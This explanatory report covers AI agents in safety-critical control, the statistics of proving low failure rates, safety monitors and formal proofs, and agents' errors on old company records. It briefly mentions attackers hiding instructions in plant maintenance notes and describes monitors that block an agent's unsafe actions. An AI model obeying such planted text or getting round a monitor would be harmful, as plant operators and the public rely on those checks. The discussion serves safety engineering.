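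Models made for robots can also work in layers. In Gemini Robotics 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) released in July, one model does the reasoning and another turns images and instructions into movements. The system can control a humanoid's whole body, while earlier versions controlled only the upper half. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes response times below one second as a requirement for operating robots safely. Google also promotes the reasoning model on speed, advertising it as four times faster than larger models. The model's average error in judging when to act, such as when to stop pouring coffee, is 0.96 seconds. That is accurate enough for switching between tasks, but if a kettle pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping that late would add about 48 millilitres too much.

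### Why driverless taxis can react in time

Some AI systems are fast enough to control fast machines. Waymo has carried paying passengers in driverless cars for years, in several American cities. Its cars use neural networks, as language models do, but engineers trained these networks for driving, and they run on a computer in the car. They take in the latest data from cameras, radar and laser sensors and calculate where other road users are likely to go and what path the car should follow. They do this over and over, each time within a fraction of a second, without having to write out an answer word by word.

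Waymo also separates fast control from slower guidance. If a car meets a confusing road closure, remote staff can suggest a way around it, but the system in the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Much like the language model in Du and Chan's survey, the staff understand unusual situations well but are too far away and too slow to correct a skid.

The taxis therefore show that slow response is a limit of today's general-purpose agents, not of AI in general. They don't show that a faster general agent could drive, since in the July robot tests, models lacked skill even when response time didn't count. Fast responses also don't prove that a driving system is safe, because safety depends on how rarely it causes serious accidents. Waymo achieved this speed by giving up generality. Its system took years of work on driving alone, and it can't play a toy piano or fill in a tax return.

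General agents may still contribute to fast control by working in advance. Berman and colleagues also had models write a control program in Python, which then ran without waiting for them. Several recent models kept a simulated four-legged robot balanced this way for nearly two seconds, which the researchers count as stable balance, and some trained a neural network for the job within four hours. Köhle and colleagues suggest a similar approach for factories, in which agents would work out a production sequence in simulation and an engineer would approve it before it ran on real machines. As with the tax programs, the finished code runs without the model, so a three-second delay affects development rather than live control. However, the code won't adapt to unforeseen faults, and the ability to do so was the main reason for putting an agent in the factory.

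## Showing that dangerous failures are rare enough

Before an agent could take charge of a chemical reactor or an aircraft, its operator would have to show that it fails dangerously no more often than the job allows. Answering within a millisecond and usually being right wouldn't be enough. For the strictest jobs, testing can't demonstrate such a low failure rate in any practical length of time, and engineers knew that long before language models existed.

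### Safety integrity levels

Many industries take their permitted failure rates from IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It sets four safety integrity levels (SIL) for safety functions, such as closing a valve when the pressure gets too high. Each level limits the rate of dangerous failures. Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure [h-1] (PFH)* describes these as hazardous failures that stop the function from working correctly. A false alarm that shuts down the plant is expensive but not dangerous in this sense.

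The standard has two scales. If a function has to act once a year or less, the limit applies to the chance that it fails when needed. If it has to act more often, or all the time, the limit applies to dangerous failures per hour. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the bands in its technical guidance. The table also gives the amount of failure-free testing needed to show, with 95% confidence, that a system is within each band's upper limit.

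| Level | Chance of failure per demand | Clean demands needed | Hours per dangerous failure | Clean running time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 30 | 100,000 to 1 million | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 1 million to 10 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 10 million to 100 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 100 million to 1 billion | 34,000 years |

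The two scales look very different, but they give nearly the same risk for a function that has to act once a year. A year has about 8,766 hours, so one failure in 100,000 hours is a chance of roughly 9% a year. If the function fails one time in ten when it has to act, the chance is 10% a year.

An agent would get only part of the failure rate allowed for a safety function. Schneider Electric explains that engineers add up the hourly failure rates of all the function's parts, and the total must stay within the limit. At SIL 2, the limit is one failure in a million hours. If the sensor and the valve account for half of that, whatever decides when to close the valve may fail at most once in two million hours.

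Aviation can be stricter still, commonly requiring that a critical system on an airliner have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. That figure covers only one critical system per aircraft, and each aircraft has many.

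### The rule of three

The testing times in the table follow from a formula that two NASA researchers used in a classic paper, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. A tester who has just seen n clean trials can ask how large p could be before such a clean run becomes a 5% fluke:

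(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Doctronic's prescription renewals in Utah, for example, numbered fewer than 600, so even if none caused harm, they could rule out only harm rates above about one in 200.

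To show that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the strict end of SIL 4, a tester needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. Showing less than one failure in 100 million hours takes 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years. One failure during the test raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials or hours, so the test must be more than 50% longer to show the same rate.

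Butler and Finelli applied the same reasoning to a system that must fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by a different method. They concluded that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run without failure, should give it an even chance of running that long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%. For that chance to be 95%, the program would first have to run for 19,000 hours without failure.

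Fixing faults during testing improves the program, but with diminishing returns, because testers find the most frequent faults first. In one military command system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. They also cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults would each have caused an error only once in 5,000 years.

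*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at SIL 4 but also acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

### Where testing is enough

The 34,000-year figure applies to functions that work continuously. Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test, because testers don't have to wait for a real emergency. If each call to a language model takes three seconds, 300,000 consecutive calls take about ten and a half days. Butler and Finelli accepted that testers can measure even extreme reliability in a slow system if each test is quick.

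Judging whether each answer was safe would take more work than running the trials. At ten minutes per answer, checking 300,000 answers would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of one person's work. An AI judge would be faster, but the AI judges described earlier disagreed with people on around one decision in ten. That is far too often for a test meant to detect one failure in 100,000.

Large fleets can also collect enough evidence when the acceptable failure rate is moderate. American drivers have roughly one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so it would take about 300 million miles without one to show that a driverless car does at least as well. A fleet of 3,000 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would drive that far in two years. But the cars would have to carry the public while the evidence builds up, and an unfamiliar city might bring new dangers.

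A system may be safe even if nobody can prove it. Littlewood and Strigini note that telephone switches in the Bell network reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990, but only years of use revealed that record. They add that where people fail often, as in some surgery, even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. The strict limits apply where existing systems are already extremely reliable, so using an unproven agent there could make safety much worse and would often improve it only slightly.

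### Why language models are harder to test

A clean test record applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Vyas and colleagues warn that providers of cloud models may change them without notice, so a plant should lock the exact version it uses, record it with every decision and replay a set of past faults after every update. Replaying a few hundred faults would catch many regressions, but it can't replace 300,000 clean trials. If a provider replaced its model every three months, a company would need to run about 137,000 copies day and night to get 300 million clean hours from each version.

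Conventional software has the same weakness on a smaller scale. Littlewood and Strigini observe that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the fault could make the program. An engineer who repairs ten lines of ordinary code can see which lines changed, but retraining a language model can change billions of parameters at once, and no one can tell from the parameters which behaviour is still the same.

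The developer's good record is only limited evidence that its next model will meet the required standard. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, starting from no prior opinion, a method that has succeeded in all n attempts has an (n + 1)/(n + 2) chance of succeeding again. If a laboratory had released ten models that all met the standard, the next would still have a one in twelve chance of failing to meet it.

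The rule of three also assumes that the test cases resemble the real ones. An engineer can load a bridge with twice its normal traffic and be confident that it will carry less. Software has no such safety margin, because it can fail on particular combinations of inputs as well as under heavy load. For a language model, those inputs include anything people write. In the Oxford study of medical advice, two nearly identical descriptions of a brain haemorrhage led to opposite recommendations. A plant agent reads maintenance notes and alarm messages, and Vyas and colleagues consider it a credible threat that an attacker could hide instructions in them. Because an attacker looks for inputs that cause failures, a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs is a poor measure of that danger.

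### Three copies of the same mistake

Engineers usually protect a system against failing parts by installing spares. Suppose three programs vote on a command every second, and each is wrong once in a million commands. Butler and Finelli calculate that if the programs fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong together is about one in 100 million per hour. If the programs are identical and always fail on the same inputs, voting doesn't help, and a wrong command gets through every 12 days on average.

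Bearings in separate pumps wear out more or less independently, but failures caused by design faults are not independent. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so even programs written separately tend to fail on the same ones.

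Copies of one language model face a difficult problem with the same training and weights, so they are likely to fail together. Randomness in how they choose words makes their answers differ, but it doesn't reduce failures much. On ShellBench, the published averages imply that at least two of GPT-6 Astra's three attempts at a task failed about 36% of the time, barely below the 37.5% failure rate for single attempts. Models from different companies would make better backups, but Toloka found that they often make identical errors, which suggests the gain could be limited.

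Shared failures also matter when the copies do separate jobs. If 500 electricity substations each have their own operator, an operator who misreads a storm warning affects only one substation. If the same model runs all 500, one misreading could affect them all at once, when the grid has no spare capacity to cover the loss. The worst night could then be far worse than before, even if the average failure rate per substation is lower.

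### What regulators have accepted so far

Regulators have mostly responded by keeping AI in supporting roles. In November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed its first detailed guidance on trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves guidance on more autonomous systems for later.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its Australian counterpart, with partners in several other countries, published principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run factories, pipelines and power stations. The agencies advised against letting language models make safety decisions in these systems and said people should remain responsible. Their advice is compatible with a joint paper that the nuclear regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published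 in September 2024, in which the regulators called for more care the more harm an AI system's failure could do and the more independently the system acts.

These documents don't rule out AI that advises an operator or helps to schedule maintenance. But AI advice can also cause harm if the operator stops checking it, so keeping a person formally in charge doesn't remove the need for evidence that dangerous failures are rare enough.

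### A simple program with a veto

Engineers usually rely on a small, separate program for safety instead of the agent. This program, called a monitor, blocks or overrides the agent's unsafe actions, as the validator does in the plant design by Vyas and colleagues. Only the monitor has to meet the required safety level, however complicated or unpredictable the agent is. Engineers can test and analyse a monitor of a few hundred lines much more thoroughly than a language model. Vyas and colleagues would also log every proposal and verdict so that investigators can reconstruct incidents.

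Du and Chan include control barrier functions among the available methods. These are mathematical rules that slow a system down as it nears a dangerous limit. In a simple version, the permitted speed is proportional to the remaining distance:

fastest permitted approach = k × distance to the limit

Suppose a tank must never fill above 10 metres and k is 0.1 per minute. At 5 metres, the level may rise by 0.5 metres a minute. At 9 metres, it may rise by only 0.1 metres a minute, and at 10 metres it may not rise at all. If the agent asks for a faster flow at 9 metres, the filter reduces it. The filter applies the same limit whether the request came from a hallucination or from an attacker's hidden instruction.

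A certified monitor can work as specified and still be inadequate if the agent proposes dangerous actions too often. A monitor at the weakest end of SIL 3 misses one demand in 1,000. If the agent proposes a dangerous action once a year, one gets through every 1,000 years on average. If it proposes one every day, one gets through every 2.7 years, and the scale for rare demands no longer applies to the monitor.

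Another safeguard is to make dangerous actions unavailable to the agent. A plant could let the agent choose only among recovery procedures that engineers have approved, though the agent would then be little help with faults nobody foresaw.

Monitors work best when a few measurements define the danger and there is a safe state to fall back on. A reactor has a maximum pressure, and operators can usually shut it down. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its monitor has to hand control to another system that can keep it flying. This approach is hard to apply to most of the work in earlier sections. No simple program can detect that a patient with blood in the stool needs a specialist, because recognising the danger is the difficult part of the job.

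### Proofs for 123 libraries

A monitor still needs evidence that it works, and for small programs formal verification can provide stronger evidence than testing. Someone states exactly what the program must do, writes a mathematical proof that it always does so, and has a computer check every step. A proof can cover all inputs, even when there are too many to test. A file of only 100 bytes, for example, has more than 10^240 possible contents.

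Such proofs have been rare because they took experts years. Verifying the core of one secure operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude proved security properties for 123 widely used open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Claude found bugs that had escaped notice for years, and in some cases it had to fix bugs before the proof could succeed. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) puts the length of the proofs at a billion lines.

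The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs large amounts of random data to see whether they crash. Each library has one or more small test programs for this purpose, and Claude turned these into proofs. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and show that each will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes.

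This is a much stronger result than millions of clean tests, but it has limits. A library that decodes images could return the wrong picture every time without crashing, and its proof would still hold. The proofs don't cover parts of a library that its test programs never call, or programs that do several things in parallel. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type less common than the x86 chips in most PCs and servers.

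Some of these limits are already changing. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a checked proof covering a complete program on an x86 processor, which AI models produced with guidance from human experts. Because the proof is about the machine code that runs, it holds even if the compiler has bugs.

Deciding what to prove remains difficult. A checker confirms only that a program meets its specification, and any program meets a specification that requires nothing. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) audits code that AI wrote together with its proofs and separates three questions: whether the checker accepts the proof, whether the proof refers to the intended specification, and whether that specification expresses what people wanted. The paper's simplest example of the last problem is a condition defined as true for every input. Similarly, a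 checker would accept a proof that a monitor approves only "safe" actions if the definition of "safe" accidentally included every action.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) also argue, in *The proof is in the spec*, that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, more of the work lies in choosing the right specification and assumptions. They are writing about a project in which Claude Opus 5.5 found and fixed real bugs by translating software into formal mathematics. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their argument is sound. For example, a proof that a monitor always closes the valve above 50 bar assumes that the pressure sensor works and that 50 bar is the right limit.

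The proofs also don't cover Claude's own behaviour. They apply to ordinary programs, for which "never crashes" has an exact meaning. Nobody has defined a good recovery plan for a damaged plant as exactly, so we can't prove anything comparable about an agent that writes one. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might eventually give almost complete assurance for small programs that solve well-understood problems, but they could not name such a problem. A monitor for tank levels or pressure is a good candidate. An AI model could now write much of the monitor's code and proof, though engineers would still have to decide which conditions are dangerous and check that the sensors can detect them.

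## Old and unstructured company records

Many organisations depend on legacy data held in scans, spreadsheets and databases in mixed formats, with documentation that is incomplete or lost. There may be nobody left who knows what a number in an old ledger means. By late 2026, the best agents can answer most questions about disordered records if they can also search documents that explain them. They do far worse without such documents. On large archives of old government accounts, leading agents of mid-2026 were wrong more often than right.

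### A confident wrong total

Suppose a water company wants to know how much it spent on pipe repairs from 1981 to 1984. Its ledgers list spending by code, in thousands of dollars.

| Year | Code 4 | Code 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 410 | not in use |
| 1982 | 430 | not in use |
| 1983 | 390 | 450 |
| 1984 | 420 | 470 |

A list at the front of the 1981 ledger defines code 4 as repairs, but a memo from January 1983 moved repairs to code 7 and gave code 4 to new pipes. An agent that adds up only the code 4 column gets $1,650,000 for repairs instead of the correct $1,760,000 (410 + 430 + 450 + 470, in thousands). The wrong total is only 6% too low, and every figure in it matches the ledger.

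A change of units can mislead in the same way. If a table switches from thousands of dollars to dollars, the total becomes so large that somebody will probably notice. But a switch from short tons to metric tonnes changes each figure by only about 10%, which could pass for an ordinary difference between years.

To get the repair total right, the agent has to read the scanned figures, find the ledgers and the memo among thousands of other files, decide which version of each ledger counts, match names and units across the years, work out what the codes meant, and then calculate the total. Most tests combine several of these steps, but the agent's errors often show which step went wrong.

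### Reading the page

Before an agent can use a scan, either the model itself or a separate program called a parser has to turn the page into text and tables. *ParseBench* (Zhang, Acosta et al., 2026) compared 14 parsers and models on about 2,000 pages from insurance filings, financial reports and government documents. In April 2026, LlamaParse Agentic, which is made by the researchers' employer, had the best overall score, 84.9%. The best system from another company, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, scored 71.0%.

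| What the system had to preserve | LlamaParse Agentic | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 90.7% | 89.9% |
| Text, with nothing missing or invented | 89.7% | 86.2% |
| Formatting that carries meaning | 85.2% | 58.4% |
| Where on the page each item came from | 80.6% | 56.0% |
| Values in charts | 78.1% | 64.8% |

The two systems score almost the same on tables and text, so a company with few charts would gain much less from the higher-scoring one than the overall scores suggest. The comparison also ran the general models at low-cost settings, although running Gemini 3 Flash with longer reasoning added only about four points at four times the price.

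Lost formatting can change what a page means. If a price list shows $49.99 crossed out next to $39.99 and the parser drops the strikethrough, both prices look valid to the agent. Small errors in numbers can be worse. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues give the example of a 2.0% interest rate misread as 0.2%, which would ruin any financial model built on it.

An agent can find the right page and still copy information from it incorrectly. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) built a test from the protocols of 150 clinical trials. These documents, which set out how a trial will run, had a median length of 122 pages. Nine agents had to turn parts of them into structured data, such as the conditions for joining the trial and the table of tests for each visit. The researchers recorded which pages each agent opened, so they could distinguish failures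 to find information from failures to copy it.

On the visit tables, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 96.0% of the relevant pages but scored only 54.7%. GPT-6 Astra opened 84.8% of them and had the best score, 86.8%. Most failures occurred because agents reconstructed the table incorrectly, typically by putting marks in the wrong cells. If an agent misreads one merged cell, every later mark on the page can shift.

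Agents also made smaller errors when copying the conditions for joining a trial, and these can matter as much. In passages they otherwise reproduced almost word for word, they changed a number 308 times and a comparison sign 167 times, for example turning "at least 100 metres" into "more than 100 metres". These changes affected little more than 1% of the roughly 35,800 conditions the nine agents had to copy in total. But a protocol has about 30 conditions, so that is roughly four changes in every ten protocols.

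Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, scored 54.7% on the visit tables, and Claude Opus 5, released in July, scored 86.0%. Since then, the leading agents have scored between 83.7% and 86.8%. Progress may have levelled off, but a few months of results on 37 protocols are not enough to show that it has.

### Finding the right document

In *AGORA*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can find scattered evidence in a workplace archive. They collected 9,664 real documents in eight fields, from farming to law, and wrote 362 questions that each have a single number as the answer. They had already converted the files to text, so the test mainly measures how well agents find and combine facts. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, both from the first half of 2026, answered 59.4% and 54.7% of the questions correctly.

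The agents typically skipped a file they needed, took the wrong value from the right file, or ignored a condition in the question. The stronger models seldom invented anything. GPT-5.5's most common failure was running out of time, turns or working memory, which happened on about a quarter of the questions. Agents tended to find correct answers early, and most long searches ended in a wrong answer. That may partly be because harder questions take longer, but it suggests that giving an agent more time wouldn't help much.

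A larger archive can make an agent less accurate even when the evidence stays the same. When Guo and colleagues merged all eight archives into one, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 54.8% to 38.5%, apparently on a sample of 104 questions. A company may therefore get better answers by pointing an agent to the right department's files than by giving it access to everything the company has stored.

### Deciding which version counts

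An archive may contain several figures for the same thing, each correct when it was recorded. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test from the data software company Databricks, uses nearly a century of US Treasury bulletins, with 89,000 pages and more than 26 million numbers. The bulletins change units, add footnotes and revise statistics months or years later. An agent that looks for a 1953 figure in a 1953 bulletin may find a number that a later bulletin corrected.

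In March 2026, three agents averaged 34.1% on the test's 133 questions. Claude Opus 4.6 got 48.1%, GPT-5.4 got 36.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 18.1%. From memory alone, the models answered fewer than 5% correctly, so the scores depend almost entirely on using the archive's documents. Agents had already improved considerably. Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA*, which presented an earlier version of the test, reported scores below 25% on its hardest questions for agents with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

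In May, OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 scored 50% and made 46% fewer errors than GPT-5.4. The 46% figure must be based on a different GPT-5.4 result from the one in March, because going from 36.1% to 50% removes only about 22% of the errors.

Databricks has since built a second test from another set of Treasury accounts, with 90 questions and about 120,000 pages. According to Databricks' *Introducing OfficeQA Pro V2*, agents with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 37.5%. This shows that a good score on one archive may not carry over to another. Agents didn't necessarily get worse after May, since the two tests use different documents and questions.

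Choosing the right version can be difficult in modern databases too. *SynthCorp* (Zhang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) simulated the day-to-day business of invented companies and kept a log of every change to the data, hidden from the agents. In one task, the agent had to count the bronze members of a coffee chain's loyalty scheme as of 21 August 2026. Five days after that date, the chain had moved members between levels and overwritten the old levels in its main table, but a separate history table still had them.

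Claude Opus 5.5 used the main table in all 12 of its runs and counted 880 bronze members instead of 826. The history table appeared in its search results in two runs, but the model never queried it. The first draft of the reference answer contained the same mistake, which was found only because the log recorded the August change. Someone who checked the agent's answer against the main table would have confirmed the wrong count.

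### Matching names and amounts

Two departments often record the same thing differently, so an agent has to recognise that two entries match before it can combine them. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, Ma, Shankar and colleagues (2026) interviewed six companies building data agents and used the difficulties they described to design the Data Agent Benchmark. It has 104 questions on 17 datasets, each spread over at least two databases. GPT-5.5 did best, answering 57% correctly on a single attempt, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro with 52% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 48%. Newer models have since replaced all three.

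In one dataset, the same book appears as "bid_123" in one database and "bref_123" in the other. In another dataset, the value of a government contract may appear as "1500000", as "1.5M", in words, or as the sum of two smaller amounts.

The agents usually handled such text by writing a short program that looks for fixed patterns. In a set of cancer records, the program searched for "male" and also found it inside "female", so it recorded some patients' sex wrongly. No agent answered any of the questions about patents, where the dates come in forms such as "dated 5th March 2019" and "March the 18th, 2019". A language model can easily read either date, but the agents' programs didn't cover all the forms. Ma and colleagues suggest that giving the agents a ready-made tool for reading dates might solve the problem.

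An AI judge sorted the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 57% to faulty programs, 31% to a bad plan and 11% to choosing the wrong data. These shares are rough, because a person who reviewed 30 of the cases fully agreed with the judge on only 20. A typical bad plan was to average each book's average rating when the question required averaging all the individual ratings. In AGORA, some models made a similar mistake, reporting 151% growth when a quantity had grown by 51%, to 1.51 times its old value.

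Ma and colleagues started with fairly clean public data and added much of the disorder themselves, for example by replacing some zeros with the letter O. The 57% is therefore not an estimate for a typical company's databases. Still, removing hints about how the data was disordered changed the three average scores by only one to four percentage points, and two of them went up. The hints could mislead an agent into repairing data that was fine. In the government contracts, however, agents without hints never discovered that the contract numbers contained errors, and they searched less before giving wrong answers.

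### Recovering what the codes mean

An agent can find and match every record and still be unable to use a code it doesn't understand. One SynthCorp task is to rank the districts of an invented Czech bank by "Net Deposit Inflow". The bank's codebook defines this as money in minus money out, excluding loans and interest, which the database marks with Czech abbreviations. Ordinary transfers have no code, and a standard database filter that excludes loans also drops every row where the code is blank. The agent has to find the codebook and write a filter that keeps those rows.

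Zhang, Garg and colleagues measured how much such documents help by giving the same model different amounts of information on 256 tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5.5 in November 2026.

| What the model could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Names of tables and columns only | 54.6% |
| The same, plus the best-matching document | 71.2% |
| Tools to search all tables and documents | 86.6% |
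| Direct access to all the files | 88.8% |

In the lower two rows, the model could also work in many steps, so those gains don't come from the documents alone. But the second row differs from the first only by one document, which added almost 17 points.

Real archives are probably harder than SynthCorp, where 91% of the facts that agents needed from documents named the exact table, column or code, and 93% of the documents included database code. A memo from 1983 might say that repairs had moved to code 7, but it wouldn't name the column in a database built twenty years later.

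Sometimes an old program is the best evidence of what a table contains. *TILES* (Sriram, Nagrecha and Gao, 2026) describes a case in which a company's own program writes stock movements to a table called MSEG in SAP, software that many large companies use for accounts and stock. In SAP's newer version, that table only displays data stored elsewhere. Programs can still read from it, but anything they write directly to it is lost without an error message. A model that sees only the program can explain it correctly and still miss that it no longer records anything. Anyone who later adds up the stock movements will get a wrong total, and neither the table nor the program shows why.

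### Editing a file without breaking it

Many office tasks require the agent to update an old file as well as read it. *DOCOPS* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 210 tasks in Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. For each task, a program checks that the agent made the requested changes and kept other specified parts of the file intact. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with written instructions for each file type, passed 67.1% of the tasks. A person who reviewed 128 of the program's results agreed with 122, so grading errors explain few of the failures.

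Performance dropped sharply as tasks grew longer. Averaged over several harnesses, GPT-5.5 passed 72.5% of tasks that needed a single edit but only 23.7% of those that drew on several documents. The other models showed a similar decline. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of all tasks in one harness that offered only a fixed set of editing tools, so the averages understate what it can do in Codex.

Excel was the easiest format for single edits but the hardest for longer work on one file. Across all models and harnesses, the average pass rate for longer work was 5.8% in Excel and 23.3% in PDF files. Spreadsheet cells depend on one another, while changing one page of a PDF usually doesn't affect the others. Agents also tended to accept a spreadsheet that looked right, even if a cell contained a plain number where the task required a formula. The number may be correct today, but it won't update when the figures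 behind it change, and readers can no longer see where it came from.

### How much of the failure belongs to the agent

Some recorded failures are only formatting differences. When Claude Opus 5.5 had direct access to SynthCorp's files, 56% of its failed runs contained the right numbers in a form the grader didn't accept, such as customers' names instead of their ID numbers. If these count as correct, its score rises from 88.8% to about 94%. On the three tasks that every model failed, 53 of the 54 failed runs reached the right answer. A person could still use these answers, but a program that expects an ID number might not be able to.

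The remaining failures were real, and many were omissions. Agents working with records from a fictional music store excluded test accounts, as one document required, but overlooked a second document that required them to exclude a six-hour outage. Agents searching patient records likewise found some of a patient's earlier admissions but missed others.

Graduate researchers answered 40 of AGORA's questions using only a text editor and its search function. They got 33 right (82.5%), while the best model got 24 (60.0%). The questions were therefore answerable, and problems with the archive can account for few of the agents' failures.

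The comparison is biased in people's favour. While building the test, Guo and colleagues threw out every question that GPT-5.5 and two DeepSeek models had all answered correctly. When they gave 102 of the discarded questions to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1, those models got 92% and 95% right. The human advantage of 22.5 points therefore applies to questions that AI models find hard, and would be smaller in a random selection of archive work. The best score in AGORA also rose to 68.3% with more capable harnesses. Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison with models from late 2026.

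### Repairs with a measured effect

Several repairs have raised scores on these tests, by very different amounts.

| Repair | Test and model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searchable notes about the company's systems | TILES, average of five models | 58.3% | 87.2% |
| A product built for company data | OfficeQA Pro V2, average of four models | 37.5% | 52.8% |
| Checking a draft against the source | Trial conditions, Qwen3.8-27B | 72.2% | 82.3% |
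| Task instructions and self-checking | Trial visit tables, Qwen3.8-27B | 32.5% | 75.1% |
| Instructions for each file type | DocOps, GPT-5.5 in Codex | 64.8% | 67.1% |

The notes in TILES raised accuracy by 64.3 points on tasks whose answers existed only in the customer's own systems, by 18.1 points where public documentation covered the subject, and hardly at all when the task already supplied everything needed. So the models mostly lacked information rather than reasoning ability. The notes also narrowed the gap between the strongest and weakest models from 22 points to 8, which suggests that a company may gain more from better notes than from a better model. For the water company, one line about the 1983 change of codes would be enough.

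Sriram and colleagues tested only 42 tasks from a single customer, and they have an interest in the result because their employer, Tessera Labs, sells a system that relies on such notes. Experienced staff had also written and organised much of this material, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model needs no data preparation. Poor organisation can undo the benefit of the notes. One agent scored about 6% on a task because its search ranked a general finance document above the specific notes. After the researchers moved the notes to their own topic, it scored about 72%. Notes can also distract a model that already knows the answer, and on one group of tasks they lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score from 98.8% to 90.8%.

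AI agents may not need a glossary if a company's files already explain its terms. Removing SynthCorp's glossary changed scores by less than three points, because the stronger models found the same definitions in the original documents. It is harder to recover knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Better parsing gives a smaller gain for scanned archives. When Databricks converted the Treasury bulletins with its own parser, agents' scores on OfficeQA Pro rose by an average of 16.1% in relative terms, or about five points on an average score of 34.1%. The larger gain on the second version of the test came from Genie, a complete Databricks product, so we can't tell which part of it helped.

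Written instructions for each file type had mixed effects on DocOps scores. GPT-5.5's gain amounts to about five tasks out of 210 and could be due to chance. The same instructions raised the score of the small model Qwen3.5-27B by 7.1 points in Claude Code but lowered that of Qwen3.6-27B by 3.8 points in Codex, perhaps because some agents followed them too rigidly.

Checking a draft against its source works best for copying errors. Lin and colleagues had a fresh session of the model that wrote each draft compare it with the trial protocol and list errors with their page numbers, for up to two rounds of corrections. They used Qwen3.8-27B because trial protocols are often confidential and a company can run a model of that size on its own computers. The check added ten points on the conditions for joining a trial, where most errors were altered words and numbers. It added nothing on naming the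 disease under study, where the model usually misunderstood what the trial was about.

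## Errors that nobody notices

Many of the errors described so far look like correct work. The tax bill that was $920 too high, the plan for the wrong adrenal disease and the total for pipe repairs all relied on figures that matched the files. If somebody catches such an error in time, it may cost an hour of rework. If nobody does, someone overpays or a patient takes the wrong drug. The harm therefore depends on three things:

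expected harm per task = error rate × share of errors missed × cost of a missed error

Benchmarks mostly measure how often an agent makes errors. The share of those errors that reviewers miss depends on the reviewer as much as on the agent, and it can rise when the agent improves. If a company has an agent draft 10,000 contracts a year and each missed error costs $5,000, one missed error per 100 contracts would cost the company $500,000 a year.

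| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Contracts with an error | 1,000 | 400 |
| Share missed by reviewers | 10% | 50% |
| Missed errors | 100 | 200 |
| Harm | $500,000 | $1,000,000 |

The newer agent makes 60% fewer errors but causes twice the harm, because reviewers who seldom find a mistake have started to skim. It would be safer than the older agent only if reviewers caught more than three quarters of its errors. That gets harder as errors become rarer. At an error rate of one in 200, a reviewer who reads 20 drafts a day comes across an error about once every two working weeks. If the newer agent has also stopped making obvious mistakes, even a careful reviewer will miss a larger share of the remaining errors.

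### False reports of finished work

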